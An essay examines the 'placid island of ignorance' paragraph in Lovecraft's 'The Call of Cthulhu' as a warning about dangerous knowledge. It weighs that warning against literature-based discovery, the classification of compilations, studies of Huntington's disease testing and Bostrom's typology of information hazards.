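# Lovecraft's "placid island of ignorance" as a warning about dangerous knowledge

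## The opening paragraph and the story it introduces

"The Call of Cthulhu" is a short story by the American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft (1890–1937). He wrote it in the summer of 1926, and the pulp magazine *Weird Tales* published it in February 1928, after its editor, Farnsworth Wright, had first rejected it. Cthulhu, a sleeping giant with an octopus-like head, has since become famous, and so has the story's first paragraph. There the narrator calls it a mercy that people cannot connect everything they know, and predicts that science will one day make those connections, with terrible results. Writers on forbidden knowledge, and more recently on artificial intelligence, quote the paragraph as a warning.

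### The paragraph, clause by clause

*The Call of Cthulhu* (Lovecraft, 1928) opens by calling the mind's inability to "correlate all its contents" the "most merciful thing in the world". To correlate things is to relate them to one another, which is only possible with things one already has. The mercy is therefore that the mind already contains all the facts but nobody has connected them.

Lovecraft then describes people as living on a "placid island of ignorance" amid "black seas of infinity", and says "it was not meant" that they should travel far. In a religious warning, that phrase would refer to a god's intention. Lovecraft's outlook has no room for a god, so the phrase looks like a leftover from older talk of knowledge forbidden by a god or an authority.

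The narrator then turns to the sciences, which are "each straining in its own direction" and so far have "harmed us little". On this account, specialisation keeps people safe because a geologist has one piece of knowledge and an anthropologist has another, and neither piece is frightening alone.

The opening paragraph ends with a forecast that some day the "piecing together of dissociated knowledge" will open up "terrifying vistas of reality, and of our frightful position therein". Dissociated knowledge here means facts that are scattered among different people or sciences and that nobody has yet connected. When that happens, people will either go mad or flee into "the peace and safety of a new dark age". The forecast is unconditional, and it doesn't allow for people learning the truth and carrying on.

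The image doesn't quite fit the argument around it. The sentences on either side place the danger in facts people have already collected, and the plot supports this. An island in dark water suggests instead that the danger lies in undiscovered facts, and that anyone who stays on the island is safe. In the context of the story, the island stands more for facts left unconnected than for facts unknown, and a person could leave it without discovering anything new.

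Aeon's *The terror of reality was the true horror for H P Lovecraft* treats the paragraph as capturing the spirit of Lovecraft's philosophy, and his letters give that reading some support. But the "I think" in the first sentence belongs to a character, Francis Wayland Thurston of Boston, who is writing in fear after the events he describes.

### How Thurston finds out

Thurston is the heir and executor of his great-uncle, George Gammell Angell, a retired professor of Semitic languages at Brown University who died in the winter of 1926–27. Among the professor's papers he finds a locked box containing a clay bas-relief, a bundle of press cuttings and a manuscript headed "CTHULHU CULT". The manuscript covers two episodes seventeen years apart.

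In 1908 a New Orleans police inspector, John Legrasse, took a statuette to a meeting of archaeologists in St. Louis. His men had captured it in a raid on a murderous cult in the swamps. Nobody could identify it until William Channing Webb, a Princeton anthropologist, remembered a similar image from a remote group in West Greenland. Legrasse and Webb had each written down a ritual chant, and when they compared the chants, they found a virtually identical phrase.

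In March 1925 a young sculptor named Henry Wilcox brought Angell the bas-relief, still damp. It showed the same creature. Wilcox had made it in his sleep while dreaming of a city of dripping green stone, and he had heard some of the same words. Angell began asking everyone he politely could about their dreams. People in business and society had almost nothing to report, and scientists little more. Many of the artists and poets had dreamed strangely between 28 February and 2 April, and over a quarter of those with anything to report described scenes and sounds like Wilcox's. Thurston believes that panic would have broken out "had they been able to compare notes". He thinks it nearly miraculous that doctors did not notice the parallels, given how many disturbances there were in asylums at the same time. Each of these people knew only one piece of the truth and was at most frightened or puzzled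 by it.

Thurston, a materialist, does not believe any of it at this stage. He suspects his great-uncle of asking leading questions, and after meeting Wilcox he decides that the sculptor had once heard of the cult, forgotten it, and then dreamed about it. This explanation is plausible until he sees an old *Sydney Bulletin* spread under some mineral specimens on a shelf in the back room of a museum in Paterson, New Jersey. It has a picture of an idol like Legrasse's, and the article is about a yacht adrift in the Pacific with one survivor, a Norwegian second mate called Gustaf Johansen.

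The matching dates convince Thurston. An earthquake and storm struck the Pacific on 1 March (28 February in America), and the dreams began then. On 23 March Johansen's party landed on an uncharted island, where six of them died. That same day the dreams grew worse, an architect went mad and Wilcox fell into delirium. On 2 April another storm came, the dreams stopped and Wilcox sat up in bed, well again. Even if Wilcox, a sculptor, had absorbed a myth without knowing it, he could not have timed his fever to a landing in the South Pacific that no newspaper had yet reported.

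Thurston then travels to New Zealand, Australia and Norway, and in Oslo he obtains a private manuscript in which Johansen describes what the sailors saw. They had landed on the risen top of the dream city, opened a vast door, and let Cthulhu out. But Thurston had changed his mind before this voyage, when he connected two existing sets of papers in what he calls "an accidental piecing together of separated things".

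S. T. Joshi and David E. Schultz, in their encyclopedia of Lovecraft's work, point to "The Novel of the Black Seal" (1895) by the Welsh writer Arthur Machen as a model for this method. In that story, scattered scraps of information, including a newspaper cutting, also reveal that an ancient horror has survived. Thurston even names Machen as someone who evokes nightmares in prose.

### What becomes of the people who know

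Lovecraft gives his characters very different shares of the truth, so their fates are a rough check on what Thurston says at the start.

| Character | What he learns, and how | What happens to him | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilcox | Dreams the city and the creature; never learns what they are | Fever and delirium, then full recovery | Dreams |
| The architect | Dreams | Goes violently insane, dies months later | Dreams |
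| Other artists and poets | Dream fragments; never compare them | Fear and puzzlement | Dreams |
| Six sailors on the island | See Cthulhu emerge | Two die, Johansen thinks, of fright; Cthulhu seizes three; one vanishes into an angle of the masonry | Sight, and Cthulhu itself |
| Briden, Johansen's shipmate | Looks back at Cthulhu from the yacht | Goes mad, dies on board | Sight |
| Johansen | Sees the city and Cthulhu, but not how they fit with the dreams | Comes home white-haired and broken; dies after a bundle of papers knocks him down and two sailors help him up | Sight, then perhaps the cult |
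| Angell | Connects Legrasse's cult with Wilcox's dreams | Dies at 92 after a sailor jostles him | Perhaps the cult |
| Legrasse | Connects his cult with Webb's | Alive and unmolested | None |
| Thurston | Connects everything | Despair, expectation of murder, death | Reasoning, then perhaps the cult |

The dreamers suffer without learning much. Cthulhu's thoughts reach them while the city is above water and stop when it sinks, so their experience is more like an illness than a discovery. The sailors suffer from seeing Cthulhu, and its claws also kill some of them. Thurston only suspects the cult of killing Angell and Johansen, and doctors blamed heart trouble in both cases. If he is right, the two men died because other people wanted to keep a secret, which is a different danger from learning a truth too awful to bear.

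That leaves Thurston as the one person whom reasoning harms. He is wretched, and writes that even spring skies and summer flowers will always be "poison to me", but he does not go mad. He calls his manuscript a test of his own sanity, and its careful dates and sources suggest that he is sane.

The 1908 meeting is also awkward for Thurston's warning. Scholars watched Legrasse and Webb do exactly what the opening paragraph warns against, joining facts from Louisiana and Greenland that nobody had connected. They responded with awed silence and then excited letters, and the society cautiously left the matter out of most of its printed record. They did not have Johansen's part of the story, though. The cultists know more than any of the scholars, and they look forward to Cthulhu's return. Old Castro, the prisoner who talks most, expects it to make people "free and wild and beyond good and evil".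 Thurston dismisses the prisoners as degraded and deranged, in openly racist language. In a university thesis on Lovecraft's racism, Nance documents Lovecraft's engagement with eugenics, anti-immigrant nativism and scientific racism, and the cult is one place where those beliefs enter the story.

Early in the story, Thurston vows never to knowingly "supply a link in so hideous a chain". He thinks Angell would have destroyed his notes if he had lived. Yet Thurston has time to destroy the evidence and keeps it all. He puts Johansen's manuscript in a tin box with the bas-relief and the professor's papers, and adds a full written account of how they fit together. Then he asks his executors to make sure the account "meets no other eye". A note, which *Weird Tales* printed as a footnote and other editions print under the title, describes the text as found among the papers of the late Francis Wayland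 Thurston. So he has died, from a cause Lovecraft leaves open, and somebody has gone through his papers as he went through Angell's. The account the reader has just finished brings together the pieces that were once scattered across Providence, New Jersey and Oslo.

### Cosmicism and science

When Lovecraft sent the story back to Wright, he enclosed a letter dated 5 July 1927, which Branney and Leman, who run the H. P. Lovecraft Historical Society, read in full on their podcast. He told Wright that all his tales start from the assumption that the laws, interests and feelings people share have "no validity or significance" in the cosmos at large. A writer who wants to convey something truly alien, he said, must forget good and evil, love and hate, and other "local attributes of a negligible and temporary race called mankind". Readers now call this outlook cosmicism, the view that the universe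 is indifferent to human beings and that human values have no standing in it. Lovecraft was explaining to an editor how he wrote, not writing a philosophical treatise, but his letter makes clear that "our frightful position" is frightful because human beings do not matter to the universe.

"The Call of Cthulhu" keeps to this only in part. Lovecraft told Wright that he had "merely got at the edge of this" in the story, which seems fair. Cthulhu comes through the door "ravening for delight" and chases a boat, and a monster that enjoys killing people is not indifferent to them. The story contains two disturbing ideas, that humanity is insignificant and that something under the sea may destroy it. The first is already public. Thurston remarks in his second paragraph that the Theosophists, followers of an occult movement of the time, have guessed that the human race is a passing incident in a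 vast cosmic cycle, and that they treat the idea with "a bland optimism".

An earlier story is a purer example of deadly knowledge. In *Facts Concerning the Late Arthur Jermyn and His Family*, Lovecraft (1921) calls science "already oppressive with its shocking revelations" and suggests that it may be the "ultimate exterminator of our human species". In the full text at Standard Ebooks, Jermyn is a poet and scholar who studies an ancestor's African papers, collects legends in the Congo about a white ape-princess, and receives her mummy in a box. The mummy wears a locket with his family's coat of arms, and its face resembles his. He realizes that she was his great-great-great-grandmother, soaks himself in oil and sets himself on fire.

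All the harm in "Arthur Jermyn" comes from an inference, with no cult or living monster involved. In that respect the story fits the opening paragraph of "Cthulhu" better than "Cthulhu" itself does. It also shows how much the horror depends on who makes the inference. Jermyn's discovery is about his ancestry, and it seems unbearable in good part because of Lovecraft's own dread of racial mixture. Members of the Royal Anthropological Institute handle the same evidence, but they burn the mummy, throw the locket down a well, and go on living.

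Lovecraft was not an enemy of science. He had wanted to be an astronomer, and Lovecraft Wiki reports Joshi's suggestion that trouble with the higher mathematics he needed was a primary cause of his breakdown in 1908. Franceschini quotes Lovecraft's history of weird fiction, where he describes the fixed laws of nature as "our only safeguard against the assaults of chaos". On that view, horror begins where those laws fail. Thurston's terror makes sense only if he trusts evidence. He gives up his materialism unwillingly ("as I wish it still were", he says) because he cannot explain away the dates.

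### The islands of Kant and Huxley

Before Lovecraft, Immanuel Kant had described the territory of the understanding as an island with unalterable boundaries in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. In the translation by Guyer and Wood (1998), the island is "the land of truth" and the stormy ocean around it is "the true seat of illusion", where fog banks and melting icebergs look like new countries and lure the sailor into voyages he can neither finish nor give up. Power (2019), in *Transcendental Horror*, places this passage directly before Lovecraft's. The two images are nearly opposites, because Lovecraft puts ignorance on the island and truth at sea. Kant's sailor searches without ever finding anything, but the danger in Lovecraft is that someone will find the truth. Lovecraft's island also lacks the permanent shoreline that nature gave Kant's, since it lasts only until the sciences compare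 their results.

The biologist T. H. Huxley used an image closer to Lovecraft's. Huxley (1887), in *On the Reception of the Origin of Species*, places humanity on an islet in an endless ocean of "inexplicability" and says the business of every generation is "to reclaim a little more land". Power's comparison does not prove that Lovecraft borrowed from Kant. The evidence for a link to Huxley is slightly stronger, because Lovecraft knew his name. A commentary at JURN mentions a footnote on Huxley to one of Lovecraft's wartime essays, but that does not show that Lovecraft had read the islet passage.

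Huxley was recalling a real case of facts being pieced together. The facts of variation, the struggle for existence and adaptation were, he wrote, "notorious enough" before 1859, but none of his circle saw that they led to the origin of species until Darwin and Wallace connected them. Huxley thought himself extremely stupid for having missed it. Other people were furious, and he thought most people hate having to revise their convictions. But nearly thirty years later, he recalled that the anger "did not come to much".

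## Does connecting scattered facts reveal truths people cannot bear?

Huxley's contemporaries got over the shock of seeing their facts connected. Thurston thinks that some day people won't. His opening paragraph sounds like a prophecy, but it also contains an argument:

1. People hold knowledge in separate pieces, divided among individuals and sciences.
2. Some of those pieces, once joined, show something that none of them shows alone.
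3. What they will show is that humanity's position in the universe is frightful.
4. People who learn this will go mad, or will give up knowledge to escape it.
5. So it is a mercy that nobody has joined the pieces.

Lovecraft's claims about scattered knowledge hold up well, but his conclusion also depends on much weaker claims about what connecting that knowledge will reveal and what the revelation will do to people.

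### Facts that nobody has put together

Thurston first attributes our ignorance to the human mind's inability to connect what it holds and, two sentences later, to the separateness of the sciences. These obstacles differ because one person can remember and compare only so much, while a community of scientists could compare notes but mostly doesn't. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) offer an explanation in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. When a specialty grows too large for its members to follow, it splits into subspecialties with their own literatures, which keeps each person's reading manageable. But the number of possible connections between specialties grows much faster than the number of specialties. Ten specialties form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so connections can be missed without anyone hiding them.

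Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found his first example in 1986. In Raynaud's syndrome, blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold. One group of medical articles showed that fish oil makes blood less viscous, among other effects. Another reported abnormally viscous blood in Raynaud's patients. The two groups did not cite each other, and Swanson found no sign that anyone had considered them together. He combined their findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which nobody had suggested in print.

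The reasoning is that if A affects B and B affects C, then A may affect C. This is only a possibility, because effects don't always carry through a chain of causes. Swanson and Smalheiser present the method as a way to notice associations worth investigating, not as proof.

Part of the proof came quickly. In a double-blind trial, Ralph Digiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group rose from about 31 minutes to about 46 after six weeks. Some patients had primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease. Among those who had an attack when first tested, the researchers could no longer provoke one in five of the eleven taking fish oil, compared with one of the nine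 taking olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness did not benefit. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial as support for his method. The trial was small and only partly successful, but Swanson had connected scattered facts, exactly as Thurston dreads, and the result was a treatment that helped some people with cold fingers.

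By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had six more examples. Eleven indirect connections led Swanson to suspect that magnesium deficiency plays a part in migraine, and more than twelve research groups later reported supporting evidence. Another finding was unwelcome but useful, because doctors could act on it. Doctors had some evidence that the drug indomethacin protects against Alzheimer's disease, but the two researchers found an indirect link suggesting that it might also make patients' thinking worse, and they told neuroscientists.

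Governments rely on the same principle to keep secrets. In the United States, officials may classify a collection of documents even when every item in it is unclassified. *Compilation* (2013), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies this rule to NASA under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The collection must reveal an association or relationship that is sensitive enough to classify and that the individual items do not reveal. Suppose one notice lists a ship's fuel deliveries, another cancels its crew's leave and a third orders food for six weeks. None of them is secret, but together they may reveal when the ship will sail and for how long. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the US Navy's Chief of Naval Operations had directed classifiers to pay more attention to compilations.

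The rule looks odd, and *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published in a periodical for classification managers, begins by granting that it might seem obvious that such collections should stay unclassified. A critic could say that harmless items can't add up to a harmful collection, and that when a collection gives away a secret, officials should have classified one of the items in the first place. That may often be better practice, but the only reason to classify the fuel notice is what somebody could work out by reading it next to the others, so a critic who recommends this already accepts that combining items can reveal a secret.

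So connecting scattered facts can reveal something new, such as a remedy, a side effect or a ship's sailing date. The sailing date is dangerous only because an enemy might use it, and the officer who works it out can bear to know it.

### Whether the truth is frightful

Nothing in these cases suggests that connecting facts tends to reveal something horrible, so Thurston needs a special reason to expect horror. His reason is that the facts will concern "our frightful position" in reality. That phrase combines the fact that human beings are unimportant in the universe with the judgement that this is horrible. The fact fits what astronomers and geologists have learned about the universe's size and age.

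Lovecraft's cheerful Theosophists accept the fact without the judgement. While Cthulhu's dreams are spreading, a colony of them in California puts on white robes for a "glorious fulfilment" that never arrives, though an architect who leans towards Theosophy goes mad. Thurston says the Theosophists' optimism masks hints that would otherwise freeze the blood. He could be right about them, but if staying calm always counts as failing to understand, nobody's reaction could count against his claim.

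Cosmicism makes the judgement harder to defend. If human feelings have no standing in the universe, neither does horror, and "frightful" describes people's reactions, not the cosmos. A defender of Lovecraft can accept this and reply that a truth might still be frightful for creatures like us, just as arsenic kills people without being bad in any cosmic sense. That would be enough for Thurston's purposes. This seems to be the best reply available, and it turns the judgement into a prediction about how people will react, which evidence can test.

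The reply is more convincing about Cthulhu than about cosmic insignificance. If the joined facts showed that something under the Pacific was about to destroy humanity, almost anybody would call that frightful, but most people would still want to know unless they could do nothing about it. Insignificance threatens nobody's life, and a person can believe in it for decades while living an ordinary life.

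Lovecraft's sense of horror may also be unreliable. The essay *H. P. Lovecraft* (2023), by a longtime reader of the stories, argues that his racism is inconsistent with his best ideas. On this view, a writer confronting the vastness outside human life should not care about the shape of his characters' noses. The essay treats this mainly as an artistic flaw, but it also weakens Lovecraft's warning about knowledge. The revelation that destroys Arthur Jermyn is about mixed ancestry. In "The Call of Cthulhu", Professor Angell's cuttings about the worldwide wave of madness include "native unrest" in India, "ominous mutterings" from African outposts and Philippine tribes whom American officers find "bothersome". Thurston takes all this as a sign of something monstrous stirring, although people under foreign rule in 1925 had more ordinary reasons to be restless. If mixed ancestry and colonial unrest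 horrified Lovecraft in much the same way as the vastness outside human life did, his horror is poor evidence that people could not bear to know about that vastness.

A prejudiced man may still be right about the cosmos, and cosmicism leaves no room for racial hierarchy, since no race matters more than another in a universe indifferent to mankind. Both points are fair, but they defend the claim that human beings are insignificant, which never depended on Lovecraft's feelings. His claim that this insignificance is horrible rested on little besides those feelings.

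### How people take terrible news

Cosmic revelation can't be tested by experiment, but perhaps the closest real case with good data is the genetic test for Huntington's disease, a brain disease that causes involuntary movements, dementia and mood disturbances, usually from middle age. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. When predictive testing began in the 1980s, doctors had no cure to offer, and many feared that people who received a bad result would be unable to cope.

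*The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) followed 135 people in the Canadian testing programme. The test raised the estimated risk for 37 of them, lowered it for 58 and left it unchanged for 40. Everyone received counselling before and after. The researchers measured distress, depression and general well-being before the test, and again 7 to 10 days, six months and twelve months after the result.

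The people with good news became less distressed. Those with bad news showed no significant change from their starting levels at any follow-up, though their distress and depression declined slightly over the year. The group whose risk had not changed did worst. Their well-being was below its starting level at every follow-up, and after twelve months they were more depressed than either of the other groups, including the people who had learned they would probably get the disease. A more recent article, *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington’s disease*, suggests part of the reason. It traces distress among people at risk to uncertainty about their genes as well as dread of the illness.

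Catastrophes were rare. *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts*, based on questionnaires sent to testing centres, reports that 44 of 4,527 people tested (0.97%) killed themselves, attempted suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital. The five who killed themselves all had signs of the disease already. But the test result clearly mattered. Of the 13 people without symptoms who had one of these crises within a year of the test, 11 had received bad news.

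Longer-term results are worse than the Canadian ones. Carriers in a Dutch programme were more distressed just after the result, recovered somewhat over two or three years, and then grew more pessimistic as they neared the age when symptoms begin. The carriers who dropped out had been more distressed before the test than those who stayed, so follow-up studies probably understate the harm. *Long-term outcome of presymptomatic testing in Huntington disease*, based on interviews with 119 people an average of 3.7 years after their results, reported depression in 58% of carriers without symptoms and 24% of non-carriers. More than a quarter of the non-carriers said they had not coped well with the good news.

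It is hard to tell how much of that depression the knowledge caused. The interviewers saw each person once, and only an earlier episode of depression predicted depression after the test. Depression is also a symptom of Huntington's itself. *Another Perspective on Huntington's Disease* reports that in a large international registry, 54.1% of carriers who had not yet developed the disease had suffered depression at some point, as had 38.5% of participants without the gene. *Do Attachment Style and Emotion Regulation Strategies Indicate Distress in Predictive Testing?*, a smaller study of 98 people tested for Huntington's or one of two similar diseases, found low distress throughout, with carriers more distressed than non-carriers only at the last follow-up.

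These studies suggest that a terrible, unalterable truth makes some people miserable, occasionally with disastrous results, but that most people carry on. Thurston allows for only two responses, madness and flight, but most of the people studied neither went mad nor fled.

Flight does have some evidence on its side. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, in *Cassandra’s Regret* (2017), studied deliberate ignorance, which they define as choosing not to know something of personal interest even when the answer is free. Interviewers visited quota samples of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, chosen to match each country's population, and asked ten questions about what they would want to know. These are some of the German answers:

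| Would you want to know... | No |
| --- | --- |
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% |
| whether your new marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% |
| whether there is life after death? | 56.9% |
| the sex of your child before birth? | 40.3% |

The Spanish results were similar overall. Only about 1% of people in either country wanted to know everything on the list.

To explain this, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero propose that people try to avoid the worst regret they can foresee. Staying ignorant counts as zero, and each possible answer gets a value equal to the benefit of knowing it minus the distress. The person then considers only the answer whose value is furthest from zero, choosing to know if that value is positive and not to know if it is negative. In one of their examples, a fifty-year-old gives −50 to learning of an early death, 0 to an average lifespan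 and +20 to a long one. This person would rather not know, because −50 is furthest from zero. Probability plays no part in the rule, so if people do reason this way, a small chance that the universe is unbearable might be enough to stop them looking. The support for the theory is modest. For instance, it predicts that people who avoid risky gambles will more often choose ignorance, and they did, but by only about four percentage points on average when the gambles involved gains.

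These surveys record what people say they would prefer, while the Huntington's studies follow people who chose to find out and did. Many people might cope better than they expect. Someone who declines to learn the date of their own death also leaves medical knowledge intact, so that choice is far from bringing on the new dark age Lovecraft described.

Whether people want to hear personal bad news is a poor guide to whether they want to hear about a discovery concerning the whole universe. The closest thing to a cosmic question in the surveys is the one about life after death. Germans who did not want to know when they would die very probably did not want to know how, or when their partner would die. The correlations among the four questions about death ran from .61 to .83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations between those four questions and the one about life after death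 ran only from .07 to .16.

The comparison fails in other ways, and they don't all favour the same side. Huntington's eventually takes away a person's movement and memory, which insignificance doesn't, so in that respect it is a harder test than Thurston's. But a carrier can rely on a counsellor, a family and perhaps a religion that the result leaves untouched. A discovery that destroyed everyone's sense of meaning would affect the counsellors too, as well as people who had never asked and had no time to prepare. The Huntington's evidence therefore can't show that people could bear any truth, but it does show that a truth can be dreadful, certain and beyond remedy without driving most of those who learn it mad.

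This also weakens the idea that failing to connect the facts is a mercy. The Canadians whose test told them nothing new knew exactly which question remained unanswered, and not having the answer did them no good. Ignorance is peaceful only for people who don't know there is a question, so anyone who believes Thurston's first paragraph has already lost that peace.

### From a forecast to a warning

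Thurston predicts what will happen but doesn't recommend a course of action. He vows to keep silent himself, but he never proposes that universities close or that scientists stop reading one another's journals. A reader who treats his forecast as a warning must also assume that people can stop the inquiry and that stopping it would do less harm than letting it continue.

The forecast as he states it rules out the first of these, because there is no point in warning people about a revelation they can't prevent. A sympathetic reader can add "unless we stop", but then it's unclear what to stop. If the danger comes from connecting facts that are harmless separately, banning a subject wouldn't address it. Someone would have to prevent the comparisons. Classification officers can do that because they already know the secret and control many of the documents. But nobody can tell which comparisons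 would reveal an undiscovered truth without making them first. The alternative is to forbid comparison in general, which would have denied Raynaud's patients their fish oil and Alzheimer's patients the warning about indomethacin.

One of the two bad endings Thurston predicts is a new dark age. Halting science to prevent the revelation would deliberately cause that dark age before anyone knew whether the truth was as bad as he says. He associates a dark age with "peace and safety", but the people living in it would still get Huntington's disease.

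Lovecraft's statement that "it was not meant" for people to voyage far does not settle whether they should, because his universe has no god to intend anything. The phrase can still mean that human minds are unsuited to the voyage, as human lungs are unsuited to water. That is a reasonable suspicion about minds that evolved to deal with life on one small planet. But people went underwater anyway, with air tanks, after learning how deep they could safely go. Being unsuited to something is a reason to prepare for it, as the Canadian programme did when it counselled everyone before they heard their results.

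## Forbidden knowledge and information hazards

The suspicion that some truths are bad for people is much older than Lovecraft. It usually took the form of forbidden knowledge, which a god, an authority or a moral rule forbids people to seek or have. Philosophers now also discuss truths that are dangerous whether or not anyone forbids them, which they call information hazards. Lovecraft's opening paragraph takes its tone from the religious tradition, but its argument is closer to the modern idea of information hazards.

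### Knowledge that somebody forbids

In Genesis, God tells Adam not to eat from the tree of the knowledge of good and evil. Adam and Eve eat from it anyway, and God sentences them to pain, toil and death and drives them out of Eden. The knowledge itself does them a little harm, since they notice they are naked and hide. Nearly everything else that happens to them is a penalty God could have withheld.

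Ecclesiastes 1:18 is much nearer to Lovecraft because knowledge brings sorrow there without any ban or penalty. The Preacher, who has spent years acquiring wisdom, says from experience that "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow." But his sorrow grows along with his knowledge, whereas Thurston thinks the sciences can accumulate facts and do little harm until somebody makes the wrong connection.

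The literary critic Roger Shattuck (1996), in *Forbidden knowledge*, traced the theme from Prometheus through Milton's Eden, Faust and Frankenstein to the Marquis de Sade and modern science. According to The American Conservative's *What Can I Know?*, he argued that until the Romantic era, when the idea came under attack, Western culture took for granted that some things are not for people to know.

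Shattuck sorted forbidden knowledge into six categories, some of which don't depend on a god. One is knowledge that people can gain only by violating somebody's dignity, which is the basis of a right to privacy. Another is dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a killer flu virus. A third is what he called double-bound knowledge. He thought that nobody can fully know a thing from the inside and the outside at once, so a reader who enters completely into a murderer's mind may lose the ability to judge him. His example was Camus's novel *The Stranger*, because some of Shattuck's students sympathized with its murderer. Lovecraft's advice that a writer should forget good and evil to convey the truly alien carries a similar risk, because a writer who managed it might find it hard to care about human concerns again.

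No one in Lovecraft's universe forbids the knowledge. If God had withdrawn the ban in Genesis, Adam and Eve could have eaten the fruit and suffered only some embarrassment, but Thurston expects the truth to do damage whether or not anyone forbids it. *The production of forbidden knowledge* explains that scholars usually divide forbidden knowledge into knowledge that people can get only by unacceptable means and knowledge with dangerous consequences. Thurston's means are acceptable, since he reads inherited papers and an old newspaper, so any objection has to be about consequences.

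Shattuck also quoted a passage by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher that reads almost like a commentary on the opening paragraph. A reader's review, *Forbidden Knowledge by Roger Shattuck* (2011), reproduces it. Rescher thought that there is nothing wrong with possessing some information in the abstract, but that it is unsafe for us because it is something "we humans are not well suited to cope with". He added that there are things we ought not to know. Thurston never quite draws that conclusion for science as a whole, though he applies it to himself when he vows to keep quiet.

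Thurston's vow shows how a prohibition can arise without an authority to impose it. *Forbidden knowledge: public controversy and the production of knowledge*, a study based on interviews with 41 academic researchers, argues that formal controls are only partly responsible for forbidden knowledge, and that working scientists also create it in their everyday practice. Thurston does much the same when he decides that the truth is dangerous and starts enforcing his own rule.

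### Bostrom's definition and his typology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, coined "information hazard", the term most people now use for dangerous truths. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as the risk that comes with spreading true information, or with the chance that it will spread, when it could either do harm itself or "enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom left out false information because it is obvious how that does damage. Since a hazard is only a risk, information can be hazardous even if it never hurts anyone. Calling information hazardous also doesn't mean that people should suppress it. Bostrom catalogued the ways truth can hurt, but deliberately did not estimate how common or serious they are or how they compare with the benefits.

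He classified hazards in two ways at once. One is by how the information travels. It may be specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, or a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb. Someone may merely draw attention to facts that are already public, offer a bad model to copy, or reveal something about themselves by speaking. Vivid wording may also stir up feelings that a dry account would not.

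The other classification groups information hazards by their effects. Information can strengthen an adversary, damage social norms or markets, feed irrationality and error, spoil valuable states of mind, disrupt computer systems, or lead to dangerous developments in technology. A single case can be classified both ways. The thought of a fission bomb, for instance, spreads as an idea and may strengthen an enemy.

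The effects divide further into more than twenty named types. These are the ones that bear on Lovecraft's story:

| Type | The risk | Example from the paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological reaction hazard | Information makes the person who receives it sad, disappointed or otherwise distressed | A dying mother gets a letter about her son's death in a war |
| Mindset hazard, a kind of psychological reaction hazard | Information changes someone's basic attitude for the worse | Too much history saps people's zest for life, as Nietzsche feared |
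| Neuropsychological hazard | Information harms people because of the particular way human brains work | A flashing scene in a 1997 cartoon sent 685 Japanese children to hospital |
| Knowing-too-much hazard | Possessing information makes someone a target | The Soviet state executed two doctors who had refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife |
| Recognition hazard | A social fiction collapses once people openly acknowledge what they all know | Two gentlemen pretend not to notice that one of them has broken wind |
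| Development hazard | Progress in a field gives people new capabilities with bad consequences | Physics made the bombing of Hiroshima possible |

Bostrom never mentions Lovecraft in the paper's text, notes or references. His first note cites Shattuck for dangerous knowledge as a theme in literature and myth. His 2009 draft opened with the verse from Ecclesiastes, but he dropped it before publication. Nothing in the paper suggests he got the concept from "The Call of Cthulhu".

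### Which hazards the story contains

Thurston's discovery makes him miserable, which is a psychological reaction hazard. It also ruins spring and summer for him, which is a clear case of a mindset hazard. The madness he predicts for everyone else would be a neuropsychological hazard if it came from some peculiarity of human brains, so that a differently built mind could learn the same facts and stay sane.

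The deaths of Angell and Johansen closely fit the knowing-too-much hazard, if Thurston is right that the cult killed them. This is also the most realistic danger in the story, since the doctors in the Stalin case faced it in real life.

Bostrom's category of neuropsychological hazards covers Briden, the sailor who looks back at Cthulhu and goes mad. Under this heading, Bostrom mentions a recurring motif in literature and myth in which merely seeing or hearing something harms a person, as with Medusa. The concept of an information hazard does not cover the three sailors whom Cthulhu snatches up in its claws, since they are victims of a physical attack.

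The dreams fit Bostrom's definition of an information hazard badly, because the definition covers true information and a dream sent by Cthulhu is hardly that. Wilcox's dream does show him a real city, but nothing suggests that he would have been less feverish if the city had been imaginary. Bostrom's own example of a cartoon with flashing lights has the same problem, since a flashing light is neither true nor false.

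Thurston believes the dreamers would have panicked if they had compared notes. This is similar to a recognition hazard, except that the dreamers don't know that anyone else has had their dream, while Bostrom's two gentlemen both know what has happened and are only avoiding saying so. The archaeologists of 1908 come closer, since a roomful of them had seen the match between the two cults before their society kept most of it out of print. But they were probably protecting their reputations more than a polite fiction. Bostrom discusses that motive too, in a passage on serious academics who avoid any topic that attracts crackpots.

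As for development hazards, Thurston's discovery gives nobody a new power. He can't do anything with what he knows except worry about it.

### Harm that needs several facts

None of Bostrom's types of information hazard is specifically for harm that arises only when someone combines harmless facts. His definition concerns information that spreads, but once Thurston has the old newspaper, he needs no further information and only has to draw a conclusion. The manuscript he writes afterwards is a much more ordinary information hazard, a single document that he expects to hurt whoever reads it.

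One remark in the paper comes close to Lovecraft's first sentence. Bostrom suggests that some mental illnesses may result from "inappropriate cross-talk" between parts of the mind that work better when kept more separate. If so, the mind's inability to correlate all its contents would be a real mercy. But he gives the idea only one tentative sentence, and such cross-talk is a malfunction that would leave a person with a disordered mind, not a true picture of the universe. Thurston's reasoning, by contrast, is sound, so he can't dismiss its conclusions.

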